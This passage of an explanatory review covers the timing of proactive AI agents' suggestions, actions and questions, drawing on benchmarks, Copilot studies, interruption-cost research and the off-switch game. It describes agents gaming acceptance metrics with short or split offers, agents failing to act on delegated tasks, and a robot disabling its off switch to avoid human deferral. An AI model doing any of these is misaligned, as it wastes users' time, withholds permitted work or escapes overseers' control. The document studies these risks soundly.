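| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 63.1% | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.7% | 67.6% | 74.4 | 79.9 |

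The judge still rejected about a third of the suggestions from Opus 4.7, the best of them. Some newer models also missed more needs than the older ones, which spoke up almost every time. Recall was 71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

Adding the graph model raised F1 for all 14 models, by 16.7 points on average, but better timing explains little of this. When Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the system but called the language model at every event, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. It fell by 8.6 points when they replaced the list of relevant files and topics with a random one. The graph model also wasn't very selective. Judging from their figures, it called the language model at about 81% of events, while only about 24% were annotated as requiring a suggestion.

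Many of the extra suggestions still passed, because annotators would have accepted either silence or some suggestion at roughly 37% of events. An agent that has to justify each interruption should probably stay silent at those events.

The answer to the question in Liu and colleagues' title is a qualified no. They compared methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen event that needs help above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The graph model scored 0.738, and the best language model in the same role scored 0.668. But the language models tested had only 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and only about 56 of the test events needed help. A classifier that needs little compute can do this job at least as well as a small language model, but it is still unclear whether it can match a leading one.

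*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) introduced PROBE, which extends Lu and colleagues' work to finding problems across long collections of documents. Tang and colleagues point out that all 1,000 of its synthetic cases contain a problem, so it can't test whether an agent stays silent when it should. PIRA-Bench does include pure noise among its 100 sequences of screenshots. ProAgentBench uses a month of computer logs and counts people as needing help when they turned to a language model. This avoids relying on annotators, but it misses needs that people didn't notice or dealt with alone.

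Working out what someone wants is hard even when they definitely want something. FingerTip-20K, a benchmark of phone use, tests how well an agent predicts the user's next intention. Liu and colleagues adapted their graph model to it and supplied the user's profile, the time, the type of place, the last 20 intentions and two screenshots. The resulting system was right in 26.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, an older model, was right in 13.8% with three screenshots and the user's full history.

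### Too little action when the user has delegated it

Models that offer too many suggestions can also do too little when their user wants them to act. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten hand-written scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. In one, the user asks only whether a monitor really costs £150, but the records show they also need a £10 cable to connect it to their laptop. A good agent should notice this, explain the full cost and, if the user still wants the monitor, schedule a stock check for the next morning. In some other cases, the problem has already gone away and the agent should do nothing.

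A language model plays the user, but fixed rules determine which requests the user approves. Each scenario has three versions of the user: one who generally wants to approve changes, one who lets the agent prepare things, and one who delegates specified actions. Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) and ran each of the 23 combinations 90 times.

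Claude Opus 5 had the highest average capability score, 65.1 out of 100, and GPT 5.6 Sol averaged about 54. The score covers meeting requests, noticing unstated needs and doing the work well. Part of the difficulty was gathering evidence, as Opus 5 scored only about 63 for retrieving the records its tasks required. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off. In one harness, GPT 5.6 Sol improved from 50.0 to 58.9 at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic has also released newer models, including Opus 5.5, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

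The gym also tests whether an agent goes as far as its user wants, which may mean preparing something privately, suggesting it or carrying it out. Opus 5 matched the user's preference in 52% of tasks, and the other models in 39% to 51%. Extra reasoning raised GPT 5.6 Sol's figure only from 51% to 54%. When the user expected the agent to carry out a delegated task, 77% of cases across all the models ended without a valid attempt, compared with 46% for Opus 5. Clumsy tool use may explain some of these failures, especially in the smaller models. But agents were also better at matching the preferences of users who wanted to review things than of those who wanted to delegate, which suggests a reluctance to act.

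Most models suggest too much when they are given a stream of desktop events and prompted to look for ways to help, but they often do too little when they have permission to act. A general instruction to be more proactive might fix the second problem while making the first one worse.

### Learning from accepted and rejected help

An agent in daily use has no annotators, but it can observe how its owner responds. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used GitHub Copilot to study what software can learn from such responses. When a programmer pauses, Copilot shows suggested code in grey, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key or reject by typing on.

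Horvitz was one of the researchers, and they adapted his threshold by measuring utility in time. Showing a suggestion costs the time needed to check it and any time spent waiting for it. If the programmer accepts, they only have to edit the code instead of writing it themselves. Copilot should therefore show a suggestion only if the probability of acceptance is above:

*P*\* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

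If checking takes three seconds, waiting one, writing 25 and editing five, *P*\* is 4/20, or 20%. The researchers couldn't predict these times well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They therefore estimated only the probability that a suggestion would be accepted, and hid suggestions whose probability fell below a chosen cutoff.

The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 code suggestions over two weeks and accepted about one in five. A standard classifier used the code, the suggestion and the programmer's recent behaviour to predict whether the programmer would accept, and it was right 81% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.10, which may be small enough for deciding when to hide a code suggestion but is far too large for the valued client, where the agent needs to be more than 97.4% confident before it sends an invoice.

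Mozannar and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if Copilot had used the classifier. At a cautious setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. At a bolder setting, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. Those rejection rates are close, but programmers accept so few suggestions that the bolder setting would have hidden about 20% of the accepted ones, compared with about 6% at the cautious setting.

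Much of what determines the response isn't in the software's records. In an earlier study, 21 programmers looked back over their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code. A classifier predicted their responses with 62% accuracy without these labels and 84% with them. Similarly, an always-on agent may have a record of its owner dismissing a message about a refund, but not of the phone call they were on at the time.

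Copilot's records also have the gap that Tang and colleagues describe, since they omit help that programmers wanted but never saw. A filter that learns from these records can widen the gap. Suppose an owner rejects several drafted travel bookings, and the agent learns to stop offering them. The owner then takes a job that involves flying every week. Because the agent no longer offers bookings, it gets no rejections or acceptances for them. Its overall acceptance rate looks excellent, and nothing in its records would lead it to offer bookings again.

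One partial remedy is to give people an easy way to ask. Mozannar and colleagues propose a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion, and each use of it would be evidence of a missed need. Another is for the agent to keep offering a few things at random and to record how likely each offer was. The developer can then estimate how a different policy would have done:

Estimated value = (1/*N*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*)] × *Rᵢ*

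Here *N* is the number of recorded decisions, *Rᵢ* is how well decision *i* turned out, and μ and π are the probabilities of the agent's action *aᵢ* under the old and new policies, given the history *hᵢ*. If the old agent offered travel bookings 5% of the time and the new one would always offer them, each recorded offer counts 20 times. If the old agent never offered them, the records contain no outcomes for such offers. The formula also treats decisions as independent, though a bad offer on Monday may affect how the owner responds on Tuesday. Randomised trials avoid some of these difficulties by deliberately varying the help.

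### What goes wrong when acceptance becomes the goal

An agent trained to win as many acceptances as possible may learn to offer suggestions too short to be much help. Mozannar and colleagues simulated this goal using 164 Python programming problems and their correct solutions. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used a model of programmers' responses to pick the version most likely to be accepted, which ideally would have been the complete solution. When the prompt included at least the first line of the answer, the model picked no more than the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it picked a single token, which may be only one word. A short fragment is less likely to contain a mistake, so programmers are more likely to accept it, but it saves them very little work. The researchers caution that the model had learned only from Copilot's own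 suggestions, which may already have been short.

An agent that runs errands and learns from acceptances or engagement could favor offers that save its owner less time. Suppose it can send one complete refund request, which takes a minute to check, has a 60% chance of acceptance and saves ten minutes if the owner accepts it. Or it can split the work into five small offers, each of which takes half a minute to read, has a 90% chance of acceptance and saves one minute if accepted. The complete request saves the owner five minutes on average (0.6 × 10 − 1), and the five offers save two (5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.5)). But the five offers bring in 4.5 acceptances on average instead of 0.6, and give the owner five occasions to open the app instead of one, so the agent will choose them and the product will look busy and popular.

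A vendor can end up with this agent without bad intentions, because it can count acceptances and visits automatically, whereas the minutes saved are hard to estimate even for code, as Mozannar and colleagues found. Their experiment shows that a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the agent is helping, though it doesn't show that any company has trained an agent this way on purpose. Tang and colleagues recommend recording corrections and reversals separately from acceptances, so that a refund request the owner approves and then cancels an hour later doesn't count as a success.

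## The cost of interrupting and the value of waiting

In the invoice example, the interruption cost of a question was higher in a deadline week than in a quiet one by an illustrative 0.3, which was enough to make silence the best choice. Researchers have tried to measure the real interruption cost, which includes the time and attention a message takes from its recipient and the errors it causes. Much of their work dates from the 2000s, when the interruptions were email alerts and instant messages.

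### What happens after an alert

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) used software on the work computers of 27 people at Microsoft to log which windows they used and when alerts arrived over two weeks. The researchers sent no alerts of their own. If someone switched to the mail or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed the alert had caused the switch.

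| | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a switch within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before reopening any program they had left | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before resuming the work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Further time before resuming the work, after a delayed switch | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

People who reacted at once to an email alert took an average of about 26 minutes to return to what they had been doing. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had just been using. One reason is that they rarely dealt with only the new message. While away from their work, they opened emails about seven times as often as before the alert. In interviews, people said they felt in control of when they switched, but they were largely unaware of how long they stayed away.

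Not all of the 26 minutes can be attributed to the alert. The researchers interpreted the delayed switches as people's own decisions to check their messages, and recovery took about as long after those. Most of the lost time seems to come from leaving a task for the inbox, whatever prompts it. An alert does harm by causing extra switches or by causing them at worse moments, and a study without an alert-free comparison can't show how many it caused. The time taken to resume work after an email also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so a few very long absences probably account for much of the total.

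In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 participants, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager back from holiday with emails to answer. Each person answered one set of 12 emails without interruption and two sets with interruptions. During the interrupted sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. In one set the supervisor's questions were about human resources, and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

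| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. The times exclude the interruptions, so people didn't necessarily finish earlier. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up and wrote less because they expected to lose time, and that this made them more stressed and frustrated. A vendor that judged its agent only by how much work the owner got done would miss that stress and frustration. Questions on the same topic as the task were no less disruptive than unrelated questions about hot dogs, which counts against the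 idea that a message is harmless if it concerns the current task.

Other experiments have found more damage to the work. Bailey and Konstan tested 50 people for *On the need for attention-aware systems* (2006). According to a later summary by Bailey, interruptions made tasks take up to 27% longer, with up to twice as many errors and twice as much anxiety. The results may differ partly because of what each study counted as an error. Mark and colleagues counted typing and spelling mistakes, which would miss a badly judged reply. Their participants could also save time by writing shorter emails, which isn't possible in every kind of work.

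### Natural pauses

The same message disrupts people more at some moments than at others. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted 12 people as they planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. They had used earlier measurements of pupil size to find where mental effort was lowest and highest in each task. In the editing task, the best moment to interrupt was at a breakpoint (a boundary between two units of activity), after the last edit and before saving. The worst was when the person had placed the cursor and was about to type.

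People took 2.1 seconds to resume their task when interrupted at the best moments, 5.7 seconds at random moments and 6.7 seconds at the worst. They also rated the well-timed interruptions as less annoying, but with so few people that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The good moments were typically only a few seconds from the bad ones, so a program would not have needed to delay its message for long.

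These delays are in seconds and those in the Microsoft study are in minutes because Iqbal and Bailey told people to return to their task immediately, whereas the office workers could get distracted by other email. A well-timed message makes it easier to resume a task, but it may do little to prevent such distractions.

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that looks for breakpoints by watching how someone uses their programs, so an experimenter no longer has to choose the moments by hand. An application can have it hold a notification until the next fine breakpoint (going from editing code to running it), medium breakpoint (moving to another file in the same project) or coarse breakpoint (leaving the project for a music player). *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), by the same researchers, had found that notifications at breakpoints caused less frustration.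 Their models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse at telling the three types apart.

An always-on agent that can read only mail and a calendar has much less information about when to interrupt. It can see that a meeting ends at three, but not that its owner has just finished a paragraph. Never sending notifications isn't a good answer either. In field research by Iqbal and Horvitz, people preferred to keep their email notifications despite the disruption, because otherwise they would have to keep checking their email.

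### A price for each interruption

To use these findings in a decision, an agent needs one number for the cost of interrupting now. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, calculate it as an average over the states of attention that the person might be in:

ECI = Σⱼ *p*(*A*ⱼ | *E*) × *u*(*D*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ)

ECI is the expected cost of interruption. *A*ⱼ is a state of attention, such as concentrating alone, talking in the office, driving or sleeping, and *p*(*A*ⱼ | *E*) is its probability given the evidence *E*. *D*ᵢ is the kind of interruption, and *u* is its cost in that state, which the researchers measured by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid it. In the example they plotted, a telephone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest.

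Suppose an owner would pay $12 to avoid a message while writing, $7 during a conversation and $2 between tasks. From recent typing and the calendar, the agent puts the probabilities of those states at 70%, 20% and 10%. The expected cost of a message now is:

0.7 × $12 + 0.2 × $7 + 0.1 × $2 = $10

To learn the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work, then had them watch the video and mark when an interruption would have had a high, medium or low cost. They trained a program to predict those labels from the person's computer use, calendar, and the sights and sounds of the office. The program also predicted how soon the person would reach a low-cost state lasting at least five minutes. An agent can use that forecast to judge whether waiting is likely to be worthwhile.

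The dollar values are the weak point. People in the Microsoft study didn't realise how long they were away from their work, so they would probably name too low a price for being left alone.

### Holding a message until a pause or a deadline

Suppose the agent has a message for the same owner. It would cost $10 to deliver now or $2 at a pause, and there is a 20% chance that a pause will begin in any given minute. On average the agent would have to wait 1/0.2 = 5 minutes. If the message loses $0.50 of its value each minute, waiting costs:

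$2 + 5 × $0.50 = $4.50

That is well below $10, so the agent should wait. If the message loses $3 in value each minute, waiting costs $2 + 5 × $3 = $17, and the agent should interrupt. Waiting and interrupting cost the same when the loss is $1.60 a minute, because each extra minute of waiting has a 20% chance of saving $8, or $1.60 on average.

An agent that waits for a pause may wait a long time. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a compromise called bounded deferral. If the person is busy, the system holds a message until they are free or a set deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

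With the figures above, a deadline would be useless. If waiting is better than interrupting in the first minute, it is still better in the twentieth, because the chance of a pause and the cost of delay are the same. A deadline helps when delay becomes more expensive over time. Suppose delaying the message costs $0.50 a minute for the first ten minutes and $3 a minute after that, perhaps because a colleague who needs the answer is about to leave.

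| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt now | $10.00 |
| Wait for a pause, however long it takes | $5.84 |
| Wait for a pause, but interrupt after ten minutes | $5.09 |

There is about an 11% chance that no pause comes within ten minutes. In those cases, waiting longer would cost $17 on average and interrupting would cost $10, so interrupting at the deadline saves an average of $7.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, give the general formula. Let *c* be the extra cost of interrupting a busy person, *f*(*t*) the value that the message loses if it arrives *t* minutes late, and *g*(*t*) the probability that the person is still busy after *t* minutes. The expected cost of setting the deadline at *t* is:

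*W*(*t*) = [*c* + *f*(*t*)] × *g*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) × [−*g*′(*s*)] d*s*

The first term covers the case in which the person is still busy at the deadline and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers every earlier moment *s* at which they might become free, when the delay is the only cost. If pauses arrive at a constant rate λ, then *g*(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*), and the slope of *W* is:

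*W*′(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*) × [*f*′(*t*) − λ*c*]

Moving the deadline later reduces the expected cost as long as *f*′(*t*), the cost of one more minute's delay, is below λ*c*. In the example, λ is 0.2 and *c* is $8, which gives the same $1.60 a minute. Some messages lose most of their value quickly, after which further delay adds little cost. A traffic warning, for example, is of little use to someone already stuck in the jam. For such messages, the agent must also compare the best deadline with never interrupting. The slope formula also assumes that a pause is equally likely however long the person has been busy. If an hour without a pause makes another busy hour more likely, the deadline should be earlier.

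Horvitz and colleagues had reason to think that short deadlines would be enough. They had data from 113 people who had set rules for when they were busy, based on the program in use and whether anyone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the average busy spell lasted only 43 seconds. Using a week of email for two employees, the researchers calculated that a four-minute deadline would have cut the number of alerts arriving during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

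These encouraging results probably overstate how well the method works. A message that arrives at a random busy moment is more likely to fall in a long busy spell than a short one. Given the reported average and standard deviation, the average wait would be about 53 seconds, longer than the average busy spell. More seriously, some of the "free" spells may not have been real pauses, but moments when someone glanced at a different window in the middle of a task. In the later Microsoft logs, people spent less than a minute in a program, on average, before switching to another.

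### Silence leaves the choice open

Horvitz's original rule compares acting with not acting, as though the agent had only one chance. Since a silent agent can usually still act later, it should compare acting now with the best it could do then. Tang and colleagues call the difference the intervention advantage:

Δ(*b*) = maxₐ *Q*(*b*, *a*) − *Q*(*b*, silent)

Here *b* is what the agent currently believes, and *a* is any permitted action other than silence. *Q* is the value of making a choice now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The agent should intervene only if Δ is above zero. Because *Q*(*b*, silent) includes the value of every later opportunity to intervene, staying silent now is often worth much more than never intervening.

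Return to the forgotten invoice, with a 50% probability that the owner wants it sent. Asking was worth 0.775 and doing nothing 0.55, so the agent should apparently ask. Now suppose there is an even chance that an email will arrive overnight and settle whether the invoice is wanted. If it does, the agent can send the invoice for a value of 1.0 or correctly drop it for 0.9, which averages 0.95. If it doesn't, the agent can ask in the morning, and waiting costs 0.05 either way. Waiting is then worth:

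0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.775 − 0.05 = 0.8125

The intervention advantage of asking now is 0.775 − 0.8125 = −0.0375, so the agent should wait. If the penalty for the night's delay were 0.10 instead, waiting would be worth 0.7625 and the agent should ask immediately.

An agent that only classifies events can't easily make this comparison, because its training labels record whether someone needed help at a given moment, not whether the agent would have known more an hour later. An agent that does value waiting can wait too long. If it consistently underestimates the harm from delay, it will wait every time it wakes and never send the invoice.

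### Deadlines and faults that spread

With some deadlines, waiting does little harm until the deadline passes, when the whole benefit disappears. The owner of the television loses little if the agent mentions the price match on Tuesday instead of Monday, but loses $300 if the agent mentions it after the shop's offer expires. The agent also has to leave enough time for the owner to notice the message and for the agent to complete the claim before the offer expires. Owners may not notice a message right away even at a desk, and they take longer if they are asleep. People in the Microsoft study left 59% of email alerts for longer than 15 seconds.

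A fault that spreads is expensive from the start. Suppose an owner's online shop lists a $90 coat for $9, and someone orders one every ten minutes. Each order loses $81, so waiting costs $8.10 a minute, about five times the $1.60 a minute at which the agent should interrupt a busy owner. If price-comparison sites copy the listing, orders will come faster and each minute will cost more than the last. Even if waking the owner at two in the morning costs $50, waiting six hours would cost over $2,900. The agent should wake the owner unless it has permission to hide the listing.

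### Agents that work without messaging anyone

Many always-on agents spend most of their time working without sending anything. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys agents that listen to what people are doing and help without demanding attention, for example by preparing materials while teachers discuss a lesson plan. The work itself causes almost no interruption for the people such an agent helps.

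The agent can prepare help straight away and deliver it when the owner is free. *Jarvis* (2026) offers some evidence that asking permission before speaking makes an agent less intrusive in group conversations. Participants' average rating on the item "not intrusive" was 3.57 when a speech agent simply spoke and 4.70 when it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. However, the hand-raising session always came second, so participants may just have grown used to the agent.

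Changing something silently is riskier than drafting it silently. In Tang and colleagues' utility formula, interruption is a separate term from mistaken actions and lost privacy, and only the interruption term disappears when the agent stops sending messages. Suppose an agent archives old emails. The benefit of archiving one correctly is 0.4, and the harm of archiving the wrong one is also 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the notification and 0.1 from retrieving the email. By Horvitz's formula, the agent should act if it is more than 50% sure. Without notifications, the harm falls to 0.1 and the threshold to 20%, but only if the owner still notices the mistake promptly. If they discover it a month later, after missing a payment, the harm might be 1.2 and the threshold 75%. An agent that ignores the risk of late discovery will treat the absence of complaints as a reason to act more freely.

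### Learning when to act, and remembering to

Methods from 2026 give agents a range of acceptable moments to act instead of a single correct one. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to follow a conversation, such as one between a mortgage adviser and a client, and start software tasks at suitable points. A second language model first reads the whole conversation and marks the turns at which each task could reasonably begin. The researchers then use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries several actions at each turn and learns from their scores. They report much better timing, and about the same accuracy as the best existing systems in the choice and details of tasks.

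Ding and colleagues' timing score gives credit for any matching action up to the end of the marked range, even if it comes before the range begins. A separate penalty applies to false triggers. In one version of the reward, a timely action has a weight of 0.05 and a false trigger 0.01. Taken alone, those weights treat a false trigger as a fifth as bad as a timely action is good, so Horvitz's formula would justify acting when the chance that the action is timely is about 17%. Another version changes during training and ends with a much heavier penalty for false triggers. The team chose these weights because they worked well in training, without measuring how a false trigger affects the people in the conversation.

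Other researchers have looked more closely at what people consider good timing. *Jarvis* counts an intervention as prompt if it comes within two turns of the problem. *FLUID* (2026) instead uses a window that opens when the user's turn ends or at the first sign of need, and closes when help would no longer be useful. Help scores higher if it arrives at a better moment within the window. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) introduces PITCH, a test for group chats that changes only when the agent's contribution appears, then compares the timing with what the participants wanted.

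An agent that waits must also remember what it was waiting for. Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have approval. If the user later mentions revisions, an agent with an ordinary memory system may retrieve the request and share the slides too early. Their system, Pro-Memory, stores each task's goal, any condition for acting, whether the task recurs and the evidence behind it. When something relevant happens, it acts, looks for a missing fact or keeps waiting. It removes a one-off task only when the agent has carried it out, or when the evidence shows that someone else has done it or that the user no longer wants it.

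The researchers compared it with other memory systems on PM-Bench, a test of delayed tasks:

| Memory system | Sonnet 4.5: tasks done on cue | Sonnet 4.5: false alarms | Haiku: tasks done on cue | Haiku: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 23% | 48% | 58% |
| MemoryOS | 58% | 30% | 60% | 84% |
| RWM | 64% | 9% | 57% | 16% |
| Pro-Memory | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |

MemoryOS, which stores and retrieves past interactions, helped both Claude models carry out more tasks but increased their false alarms. With Haiku, the smaller model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 84%. With more memory, the agent had more reasons to act but was no better at recognising the right moment. Pro-Memory improved both measures, although Sonnet 4.5 still missed about a quarter of the tasks. Newer models would probably miss fewer.

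### The missing cost of interruption

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of intervention timing, Tao An (2026) argues that recent agent research has largely lost sight of the cost of intervening. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers modelled interruption costs rigorously but had no software that could do much for the user. The agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but their designers have rediscovered only parts of the cost. One project penalises false alarms, another estimates mental workload, and others consider social awkwardness or the price of computing. The two groups of researchers have hardly cited each other.

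The criticism fits much of the experimental work. ProActor's penalty for a false trigger is the same whether the client is chatting or reading out an account number. The judge in Lu and colleagues' desktop benchmark rejects unwanted suggestions without estimating how much each would have disrupted the user. The criticism fits the theory less well, because Tang and colleagues include interruption in their formula. However, they leave its weight for other researchers to choose.

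Choosing that weight is difficult because there is no agreed measure of success. As An points out, designers of mobile health apps can randomise whether to send a prompt at each opportunity and then check a validated short-term outcome, such as how much the person walks soon after a prompt to exercise. A general assistant might claim a refund in the morning and hold back an angry letter to a landlord in the afternoon, and no single short-term measure covers both. So An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit cost for interrupting, and tests its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The scores distinguished the sample policies, but they don't establish how much a badly timed message harms the person who receives it.

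## When to ask, and what to do if no answer comes

Suppose an agent has found a cheaper hotel for its owner's trip to Leeds and could switch the booking. There is a 70% chance that the owner would be pleased, which is worth +4. There is also a 30% chance that they picked the first hotel for a reason the agent can't see, such as a friend who lives next door, and then switching is worth −6. Leaving the booking alone is worth 0. If the agent switches without asking, the average result is:

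0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0

If it asks, and the owner always answers correctly, it switches only when the owner wants it to:

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

The question is therefore worth 1.8, less whatever it costs to interrupt the owner and wait for the reply.

### What makes a question worth asking

All of that 1.8 comes from the cases in which the answer stops the agent from switching. If no answer could change what the agent does, the question is worth nothing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this principle into a rule for language-model agents. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected utility of the agent's best action, given its current beliefs *b*. For each possible answer *y* to a question *q*, the agent works out what it would then believe, *b*ᵧ, and how much its best action would then be worth. The value of the question is:

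VoI(*q*) = Σᵧ *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) × *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

The agent asks its best question if this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise acts on what it already believes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. The agent may not know whether its owner prefers a bath or a shower, but if both hotels have both, the answer is useless. An agent that is fairly confident may still have good reason to ask, as with the invoice to the valued client. If the chance that the owner would object were only 5%, but the new room were non-refundable and a mistake meant a loss of 60, switching would be worth 0.8 (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 60) and asking 3.8. Asking would then gain 3.0 over switching, a bigger gain than before, although the agent would be much surer of the owner's wishes.

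Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. One game mixed guessing animals with diagnosing illnesses, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relied on the model's own probabilities and predictions of the user's replies, so an overconfident model would still ask too few questions. The rule also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

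### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used similar reasoning to explain why a machine might let a person turn it off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three choices:

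- It can act immediately, which gives the person a utility of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

Waiting in this game works like an approval step. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of letting the person decide, minus that of the better of the other two choices:

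Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. A person with perfect judgment allows every action worth zero or more and stops the rest. In the hotel example, Δ is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, which equals the value of the question.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person is a perfect judge, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Such a person allows the action only if it is good for them, so letting them decide prevents bad actions without blocking good ones. Δ remains positive even when the robot is highly confident that the action is good, though it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

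The proof depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. More generally, a robot that is certain what the person wants will wait only if it believes the person never makes a mistake.

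The robot itself estimates how well the person judges, so an agent that overrates its own understanding may conclude that its owner's judgment is too poor to defer to. Designers could make the agent less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot can also lose its incentive to wait if it has another way to find out what the person wants. It might then disable the off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. The game therefore gives a good reason to build agents that estimate their own uncertainty accurately, but it doesn't replace explicit limits on what they may do.

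### Good, fallible and automatic approvers

The game's formula also gives the value of asking an imperfect owner about the hotel. These figures leave out the cost of asking:

| How the owner answers | Calculation | Value of asking and following the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0.7 × 4 | 2.8 |
| Wrongly a fifth of the time, either way | 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 6 | 1.88 |
| By tossing a coin | 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 | 0.5 |
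| Approves everything | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 | 1.0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |

Acting without asking is worth 1.0. If the owner's error rate is *e* in both directions, asking is worth 2.8 − 4.6*e*. Asking is therefore still worth about 1.9 when the owner is wrong a fifth of the time, and it remains better than acting alone until *e* reaches about 39%. If the question itself reduces that value by 0.5, the threshold falls to about 28%.

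People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is set so that the owner wrongly rejects a good switch a fifth of the time, they wrongly approve a bad one a ninth of the time, because the bad switch matters more. Asking is then worth 2.04 instead of 1.88. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, arguing that this smooth curve and the original's bell-shaped beliefs are usually unrealistic.

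If an owner approves everything, the agent makes the same bookings it would have made alone, only later and after an interruption, so the true value of asking is below 1.0. Every booking will still be logged as approved by a person. Approving everything also removes the agent's incentive to defer to the owner in the off-switch game, since Δ is zero before counting the delay and interruption and negative after. An agent that cared only about expected utility would stop asking once it learned that its owner approves everything.

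### Questions that pay off later

An always-on agent may also benefit from asking today about something it will need to know next month, when its owner is asleep. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. An agent that asks about this while helping with a related task can later decline an invitation to a crowded event that it would otherwise have accepted.

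Wu and colleagues built a test with 20 invented users, each played by a language model, and 284 hidden preferences of this kind. They chose preferences that a sensible assistant would probably violate if it didn't know about them. The agent first worked through about 28 everyday tasks for each user and could ask any question. If a question matched a hidden preference, the user revealed it. The user then went offline, and the agent faced one new task for each preference. Software checked the agent's first relevant decision, since an absent user couldn't correct a mistake.

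The researchers ran eight models in four ways: with no special instruction, with a general reminder that they could ask about lasting preferences, with an instruction to ask in every session, and with the relevant preference supplied. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | No instruction | Reminded | Asked every session | Preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
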